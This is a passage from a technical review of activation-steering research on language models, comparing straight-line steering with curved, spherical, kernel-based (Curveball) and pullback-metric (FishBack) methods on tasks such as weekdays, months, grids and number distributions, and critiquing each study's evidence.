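| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring centroids, and for letters and ages the researchers supplied the order of the centroids. If the 91 ages had random hidden states in a high-dimensional space and output distributions with no overlap, the steps between neighbours would all be about the same length within each space. Distance along either curve would then be nearly proportional to the difference in age, so the two distances would correlate almost perfectly, even though the direct distance from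 40 to 41 would be about the same as from 40 to 90 in both spaces.

The lower correlations also compare a straight line in one space with a curve in the other, so they would be imperfect even if the two curves had the same shape. A flat, evenly populated circle would give a correlation of about 0.98, so the 0.89 for weekdays suggests a layout that bends out of a single plane, as the explanation for the jumps requires.

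The reverse test is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues choose 20 points along the output curve and search for a path of hidden states that produces those outputs. The path is a spline with ten adjustable control points in the first 32 of the 64 components. The search starts from the straight line between the centroids and minimises the squared Hellinger distance between the actual outputs and the chosen ones. They then compare the result with the curved steering path:

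R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the optimised points to the curved path)/(sum of squared distances from the optimised points to their mean)

The search moved the path towards the hidden curve in all four tasks, although its targets came only from outputs. Some detour was inevitable, because a straight line that skips Tuesday cannot produce the outputs for Tuesday. But the detour also passed fairly close to the natural hidden states for the intermediate concepts, even though states far from these could have produced the same outputs, since many changes to a hidden state leave the output almost unchanged.

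The agreement is only partial, especially for ages. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate R² only in the dimensions that contain 99% of the curved path's variance, so the optimised path can deviate in any other dimension without lowering the score.

### Grids, a cylinder and a car

The layout of weekdays probably reflects how people write about them, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tested concepts that exist only within a prompt. They assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder. Each prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words in which consecutive words were neighbours. Given enough context, Llama 3.1 8B learns to predict the neighbours of the current word, and on the cylinder it gives them over 80% of the probability.

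The hidden states form a curved sheet with two coordinates instead of a line with one. Steering along the sheet can change either the row or the column while barely affecting the other, but straight steering again jumps between the endpoints. Distances along the hidden and output sheets correlate at 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder, compared with 0.90 (grid) and 0.81 (cylinder) for straight-line distances. The sheets were fitted using the known positions of the words, so the experiment shows that the layout is useful for control, but not that it can be discovered without labels.

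A third experiment uses Mountain Car, a simple control problem in which a car must gather momentum to escape a valley. A recurrent network predicts the next image of the car from the previous image and the chosen action. Wurgaft and colleagues steer the network's 64-dimensional image representation from one position to another. On the curved path, the car in the decoded images moves smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, it becomes blurred or appears in an ambiguous place, then jumps to its destination. Because a real car passes through every intermediate position, we know what the images in between should look like, whereas we have no such standard for what lies between two weekdays.

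The reverse test for the car is less convincing. The optimised path lies 0.29 from the hidden curve on average, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. But the "output" that the optimisation matches is a set of probabilities calculated from the distances between the hidden state and points on the hidden curve itself, rather than the predicted image. Matching those probabilities pulls the state back to the curve almost by construction. The car's distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances, but the same definition of output weakens this evidence too.

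### Are the states on the curve natural?

A point can lie on a fitted curve without resembling any state the model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues tested this for the arcs between weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered around the weekday curve at layer 2, later hidden states barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. A small move had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B, and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Steering at layer 28 produced a much smoother response.

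The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may therefore depend on steering close to the output, where a state between two days translates fairly directly into probabilities for both. When steering is applied earlier in the model, the later layers turn the same gradual movement into steps. Gupta and colleagues interpret these steps as a sign of seven discrete states, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural states.

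Gupta and colleagues also searched for inputs whose representations lie on the arcs between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift the representation of a day towards its neighbour, which suggests that the arcs might encode the time of day. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Steering halfway to the next day along the curve changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length off the curve, in the direction of the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

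Uncertainty between two days does not produce hidden states along the arcs between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state at the full stop mostly stays aligned with one of the two days. It moves towards the centre as the odds become more even, and at an even split it is 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when one day is certain.

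This complicates the claim that leaving the curve is unnatural, because uncertain states lie inside it. In Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues themselves found that weekday questions with larger numbers of days make the model less certain and produce several circles, which together resemble a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three circles keeps the days in order, with more uncertainty on each successive circle. A single curve through the average outputs leaves out this uncertainty dimension, so its energy also penalises outputs that are natural but uncertain.

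### Adding a vector instead of replacing the state

Ordinary steering keeps the prompt's own hidden state. If that state is a + e, where a is the class mean and e is the prompt's own deviation from it, adding t(b − a) gives

(1 − t)a + tb + e

The state moves parallel to the chord and keeps e. Keeping e can matter a great deal in natural text. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday and found that states for the same day scatter by 0.65 times the circle's radius. They then substituted the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average state across all seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, so the context mostly shifts all seven days together. Adding b − a preserves that shift, while replacing the whole state with a point on the chord erases it.

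Adding works better for some kinds of vector than for others. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides hidden space into regions and steers Gemma 2 2B with their centroids. Moving hidden states towards a centroid scored 0.24 on average, compared with 0.124 for adding the centroid as a vector. But a centroid includes the region's absolute position, most of which would cancel in a difference between two centroids. The result is therefore not direct evidence against difference-of-means vectors.

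### A halfway mean with the wrong spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a case where the steering vector is added and the intermediate concepts clearly exist. The prompts are lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, Llama 3.2 1B gives next-number probabilities that closely match the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. Linear probes distinguish nine means from 300 to 700 with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer.

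The researchers subtract the average last-layer state for a mean of 300 from the average for 700. Adding half of this vector to states for 300 should give a mean of 500 and leave the standard deviation at 100. The mean reaches 500, but the predicted distribution becomes much wider. Steering along a spline through the average states for intermediate means keeps the standard deviation closer to 100. Steering along the difference between the probe weights for 300 and 700 also moves the predictions away from the intended family of distributions.

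No further transformer layers follow the last-layer states, only normalisation and the output matrix, so the layout of these states must account for most of the problem. The task itself does not require a bent layout. If the logits followed a normal curve exactly, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give

−(x − 300)²/(4σ²) − (x − 700)²/(4σ²) = −(x − 500)²/(2σ²) + constant

where x is the number and σ the standard deviation. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original width.

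The failure may occur because the model's predictions are not exactly normal in the tails. If each prediction spread 1% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1,000, the standard deviation of each endpoint would rise only from 100 to about 105. But averaging their logits would give a standard deviation of about 194, because each distribution would give non-negligible probability to numbers near the other's mean. Normalisation probably doesn't cause the widening. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is shorter than either, so normalisation would enlarge the logits and make the distribution narrower.

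A model can make wide predictions without being steered. When the numbers in a prompt switch from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adapts quickly, but its predicted standard deviation first rises and takes about 300 tokens to settle. Someone who saw equally many numbers from both distributions and believed they came from a single normal distribution would estimate a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Steering along a straight line misses its target of a new mean with the old standard deviation, but it may still pass near states that the model reaches when it is unsure which mean applies.

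Changes in mean and standard deviation also don't combine by addition. One displacement changed the mean and another changed the standard deviation, both starting from the state for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Adding both to that state did not produce the actual state for the new mean and standard deviation, so the displacement for a change in mean depends on the starting standard deviation.

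## Do steering methods that follow the local geometry do better?

Plain steering adds the same vector αv to every hidden state. Several newer methods compute a different step for each starting state. They use different sources of geometric information, such as the length of the hidden state, the arrangement of training states, or the response of the later layers. A comparison with plain addition is only informative if both methods use the same data, receive the same amount of tuning and change the target behaviour equally. Few experiments so far meet all three conditions.

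### Turning a hidden state instead of shifting it

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. If h has length n and v is a unit vector perpendicular to it, adding nv turns the state by 45° and makes it 41% longer. Spherical steering changes only the direction. It turns h towards v, in the plane that contains both, until the cosine between them reaches a chosen value γ:

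h′ = n(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v. The state moves along an arc of a sphere centred on the origin of hidden space. As in RISE, the sphere is the same for every concept. The weekday circle has its own centre, so turning a state towards "Friday" in this way does not generally follow the circle.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tests two assumptions behind spherical steering, including that hidden states have nearly equal lengths, in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, the standard deviation of the lengths is typically 10 to 15% of their mean, and it is small only in the final layer. Gemma's hidden states do not lie near a sphere.

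The other assumption is that the length of a hidden state carries no information about concepts. Linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well on hidden states rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while classifiers that received only the length stayed close to chance. This is good evidence that these concepts are encoded mainly in the direction, but weaker evidence for rotating hidden states instead of adding a vector to them, because adding a vector also changes the direction.

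To compare the two operations directly, the researchers chose α separately for each token so that addition reached the same cosine γ as rotation. The two resulting states differ only in length. If h starts perpendicular to v, addition makes it 1/√(1 − γ²) times as long, which is 1.4 times at γ = 0.7. Rotation steered better at small γ but did more damage to general abilities, measured by accuracy on a knowledge test and by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary text. The increase in perplexity was much larger at high γ.

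Preserving the length exactly does not seem to explain the improvement. Addition followed by rescaling to the original length produced worse text than addition alone. When the researchers varied the length after a rotation to γ = 0.7, a 20% increase gave the lowest perplexity in every fold of the data. At small γ, slightly reducing the length tended to improve steering. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* therefore recommends controlling angle and length separately.

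The researchers suggest that a longer state has more capacity to hold both the new concept and the old context. A simpler explanation, based on the architecture, is that extra length would protect a state from later changes. Each layer normalises its input, so the layer after the intervention computes the same output whether the state is long or short. But every later layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the same output turns a long vector less than a short one. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

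### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, take the geometry from the hidden states that a model produces for a concept. To measure how curved their layout is, they train several variational autoencoders. Each compresses a hidden state into a short code z, and its decoder turns the code back into a hidden state. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix JᵀJ measures how far the decoded state moves when the code changes slightly. The geodesic between two codes is the shortest path by this measure, and the distortion ratio is

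R = (length of the geodesic)/(straight-line distance between the codes)

For 500 random pairs per concept, many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts such as power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Raval and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the hidden states is not linear.

The ratio cannot support this conclusion, because it divides a length in hidden space by a length in code space. A decoder that multiplies every code by five gives R = 5 for every pair, even though its output is flat. A decoder that stretches one coordinate by five and leaves another unchanged also has flat output, but gives ratios between 1 and 5. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded hidden states would fix this and give the kind of length ratio that *PersonaManifold* uses.

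Noise can inflate even the corrected ratio, making a straight path look curved. Suppose seven class means lie on a straight line in 64 dimensions, one unit apart, and we estimate each from seven hidden states whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every dimension. The path through the estimated means will be about 1.6 times as long as the straight line between its ends. One could detect this error by splitting the data in half and checking whether the paths estimated from each half bend the same way.

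The steering method itself does not use the distortion ratio. It relies on kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products of coordinates as well as to the coordinates themselves. The kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y + c)ᵖ

with p = 2 or 3. For two coordinates, p = 2 and c = 1, it equals the ordinary dot product of two lists of the form (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). For the 2,048 coordinates of Llama 3.2 1B, such a list would have about 2.1 million entries, but kernel PCA never writes it out, because it needs only the kernel values between pairs of hidden states.

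Let φ(h) be the first 20 kernel components of h, and let ψ be an approximate inverse that turns components back into a hidden state. With z as the unit vector from one class mean to the other among these components, the steered state is

h′ = h + ψ(φ(h) + αz) − ψ(φ(h))

The step is straight in component space but usually curved in hidden space, and its direction and length depend on h. The part of h that the 20 components don't capture stays unchanged. With p = 1, ψ is linear apart from a constant, so the displacement is the same for every h and the method reduces to plain steering.

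Raval and colleagues first test Curveball on artificial data. They place two classes on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, map the points into 512 dimensions, and vary the curvature parameter κ from 0.1 to 20. Below κ = 2, Curveball and plain steering perform about equally. Above κ = 10, the states Curveball produces lie about three times closer to the training data than those from plain steering. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball gets at least as close to the target class as plain steering in 72.9% of cases.

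Some of this advantage comes from how the experiment was set up. Here ψ returns a weighted average of training states, so it cannot produce a point far from the data at any strength, whereas a straight step has no such limit as α grows. The range of α is also the same for every sphere, although the radius shrinks from 100 to 0.5, so a strength that suits a large sphere will overshoot on a small one. The experiment does not compare Curveball with a straight step of the best length for each sphere.

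The tests on language models used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. For open-ended text, it gives the increase in a score that another language model assigned on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
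|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (text) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (text) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (text) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (text) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

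Curveball does better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, plain steering does better in five, and one is a tie. Nearly all of Curveball's clear gains are on the multiple-choice questions. In Llama, plain steering is better for three of the four styles of text, by a wide margin for rudeness. In Phi, plain steering barely changes the multiple-choice answers but raises the text scores by 61 to 90 points. The linear vectors can evidently steer Phi, so their weakness on the multiple-choice questions may be due more to the range of strengths or the answer format than to curvature. The table also compares only the size of the effect, not the damage to other abilities at the chosen strengths.

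Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's success to its ability to adapt the steering direction to each input. Small Curveball steps from different starting states fall into several groups of directions, which a single vector can only average. However, their main example is corrigibility in Llama, where plain steering had the larger effect, so adapting the direction does not guarantee better steering. They also propose a diagnostic, the correlation between the length of Curveball's step and the distance from a state to its counterpart in the other class. In Llama, the correlation is 0.38 to 0.54 for the three choice behaviours on which Curveball did better and −0.42 for corrigibility, but it is close to zero for most styles of text.

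Fitting the kernel takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training states, so Raval and colleagues use at most 2,000 of them when they tune it. They choose the kernel's settings by how well it reconstructs held-out states, which guards against some overfitting but does not test whether the fitted curve helps with steering. When Llama generates text, processing 2,000 stored states three times adds only about 12 million multiplications per token, or 1% of the model's own.

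### FishBack and the pullback metric

*FishBack* uses the later layers' response to changes in the hidden states to find the step that changes a concept by a given amount while disturbing the rest of the prediction as little as possible. We cannot infer which changes those layers will respond to from the arrangement of the hidden states.

Let λ be the final vector and J the Jacobian of λ with respect to the hidden state h. A small step δ changes λ by approximately Jδ. To second order, a change Δ in the final vector causes a KL divergence of ½ΔᵀHΔ between the old and new predictions. H is the covariance matrix of the stored token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. It is large along directions that separate the tokens the model is choosing between. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

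KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback metric. It carries the measure of change at the output back to the layer where the step takes place.

Now let β be a direction at the final vector that represents a concept, such as the change from "run" to "runs". The gradient of the concept's score with respect to h is q = Jᵀβ, so a step δ changes the score by q·δ to first order. To change it by ρ at the lowest cost, we minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be parallel to q, since otherwise we could lower the cost without changing q·δ. If G is invertible, this gives

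δ = ρ G⁻¹q/(qᵀG⁻¹q)

For example, suppose G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. The step v along the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which gives ½vᵀGv = 12.6. The best step is (0.01, 0.99), which changes the score by the same amount but lowers ½vᵀGv to 0.5, because it moves very little in the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If q were (1, 0), both methods would take the same step. The gain therefore depends on how the gradient is spread across sensitive and insensitive directions, and on how much those directions differ in sensitivity.

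The formula also addresses Yao and colleagues' objection to using probe weights as a steering vector. Under any invertible change of coordinates, the gradient q transforms like a set of weights, but G changes too, so G⁻¹q transforms like a displacement. In practice, G is nearly singular, so *FishBack* adds a multiple of the identity to it. The solution then still transforms like a displacement under rotations and uniform rescaling, but not under every change of coordinates.

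In GPT-2 Small, G differs by more than 97% from the closest multiple of the identity matrix at all four layers tested. Its effective dimension, which is low when a few directions account for most of the sensitivity, rises from 2.4% of the 768 dimensions at layer 3 to 17% at layer 11. The two measurements are closely related, since a metric that weighted a tenth of the directions equally and ignored the rest would differ by 95% from the closest multiple of the identity.

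The geometry that *FishBack* describes as non-Euclidean need not be curved, because curvature depends on how G changes from point to point. If G were the same at every hidden state, one linear change of coordinates would turn it into the ordinary Euclidean metric, and every geodesic would be a straight line. Unequal sensitivity across directions at one point only affects which straight step is best.

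### Many small steps

Because J and H describe the model at one hidden state, the best step is reliable only near that state. The natural remedy is to take a short step, recompute both matrices at the new state, and repeat. On the weekday circle, for example, dividing the one-day tangent step into 30 parts and recomputing the tangent for each reduces the overshoot from 34% to 1.3%. Taking all 30 parts along the original tangent would leave it at 34%.

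*FishBack* also takes 30 steps. In GPT-2 Small, it recomputes everything exactly at each step. This would take too much computation in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, so for these two models it estimates the 50 most important directions of G from about 280 partial runs of the model. It then updates H and the gradient q at each step but keeps the Jacobian inside G fixed at its initial value. Re-estimating the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the errors in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of having a current one.

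A test on small artificial models suggests that *FishBack*'s direction stays useful over longer distances than the cost formula does. Typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times the radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate, but the direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact best direction. Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps likewise predicted directions better than lengths.

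The main experiments use three changes of verb form ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran"). Each method steers the same contexts until the new form has 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the combined probability of both forms. The researchers then compare the methods' side effects, measured as the KL divergence over all other tokens. Matching the methods by effect is much fairer than comparing them at equal steering strengths. The table shows the median ratio of each other method's side effect to *FishBack*'s, with the share of cases in which *FishBack* had the smaller side effect in brackets.

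| Model | Gradient ascent | Difference of means | Best of five baselines in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 (80%) | 1.42 (69%) | 1.25 (64%) |
| Llama 3 8B, early and middle layers | 1.79 (70%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.64 (64%) |
| Qwen3 8B, early and middle layers | 2.45 (87%) | 1.77 (71%) | 1.49 (67%) |

Gradient ascent is the closest control because it also recomputes the gradient for every prompt and step but ignores the metric. The ratios of 1.30 to 2.45 thus measure what the metric adds. The difference of means uses a single vector for all prompts, yet in Qwen it appears to have smaller side effects than gradient ascent. This comparison is rough because the two columns cover partly different cases, but it suggests that following the local gradient is not enough to beat a fixed vector. Unlike a difference of means, which is an average of real displacements, a gradient needs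 a metric to define a displacement.

According to the second-order theory, gradient ascent can never cause less total change in the output than the best step, but *FishBack* still did worse than gradient ascent in about a fifth of the cases in GPT-2. This may be because it does not take exactly the step in the formula. To guarantee progress, it fixes the cosine between the step and the gradient at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models, and uses the metric only to choose the perpendicular part. In the example with G = diag(100, 1), a cosine of 0.3 would raise the total change in the output to 61.6, nearly five times that of the plain gradient step. The theorem does not cover this modified step, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

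The advantage over gradient ascent disappears about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Across all baselines, only 1 of 18 comparisons in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen remained statistically significant at that depth. G is more even there, so correcting for it helps less.

*FishBack* also needs far more computation than adding a stored vector. The Llama experiments took 10.8 hours of GPU time for 450 cases, or 86 seconds per case, and each case changes the prediction of a single token. Steering longer text would require either repeating the calculation for every token or reusing a direction away from its base point. The experiments test neither option, and they do not include behaviours such as honesty or refusal, which a model expresses over many tokens.

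### Geodesics under a learned metric

*FishBack* takes steps from one hidden state without a fixed destination. If the destination is known, the pullback metric also defines a geodesic to it, the path along which the output changes least in total. Oozeer and colleagues look for such paths at layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, on the weekday, month, letter and age tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used for spline steering.

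Instead of running the later layers to obtain a Jacobian at every point, they train a small network φ to encode hidden states. It learns to make the distance between two codes match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The metric at h is then

JᵀJ + εI

where J is now the Jacobian of φ and ε is a small positive number. Without εI, moving in any of the thousands of directions that leave the code unchanged would be free. A numerical search adjusts the points between two fixed class means until the path is as short as possible. The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

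Energy measures how far the outputs along a path stray from natural ones, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' work, but here it is an average over the path instead of a sum:

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight path | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
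| Probability of target at the end, straight path or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Probability of target at the end, learned metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Intermediate answers reached, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| Intermediate answers reached, learned metric | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned metric produces the most natural outputs for weekdays and months, but the least natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the larger number of possible answers, and suggest that the other methods score well on those tasks partly because they barely change the model's behavior.

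The higher probability of the target at the end comes from how the researchers insert the states, not from the metric. All three paths run between the same two class means, so they have the same endpoints. For the learned metric, the researchers replace all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state, but for the straight path and the spline, they replace only 64 principal components and keep the rest of the prompt's own state. A straight path with full replacement would end at the same state as the learned path, so the target would have the same probability there.

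The different replacement may also explain much of the lower energy. On the straight and spline paths for weekdays, the model's most likely next token was a day at only 4 to 5% of the points, compared with 100% on the learned path. Such paths provide little information about the order of the days, which may be why the spline does no better than the straight line here. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, the spline's energy was about a third of the straight line's. When Oozeer and colleagues trained 22 encoders on the 64 components instead, none steered better than the straight path. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and list a straight path in all 4,096 dimensions as a next step.

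For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric by differentiating through the remaining layers, which took about three minutes per pair of days instead of 30 seconds. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints and had the same energy. They take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. But two different metrics would also give nearly identical paths if both paths stayed close to the straight line. The results for ages are compatible with this, because the model skips 86% of the intermediate ages, much as it does in straight-line steering. Measuring how far the learned paths bend away from the straight line would show whether the metric affects them.
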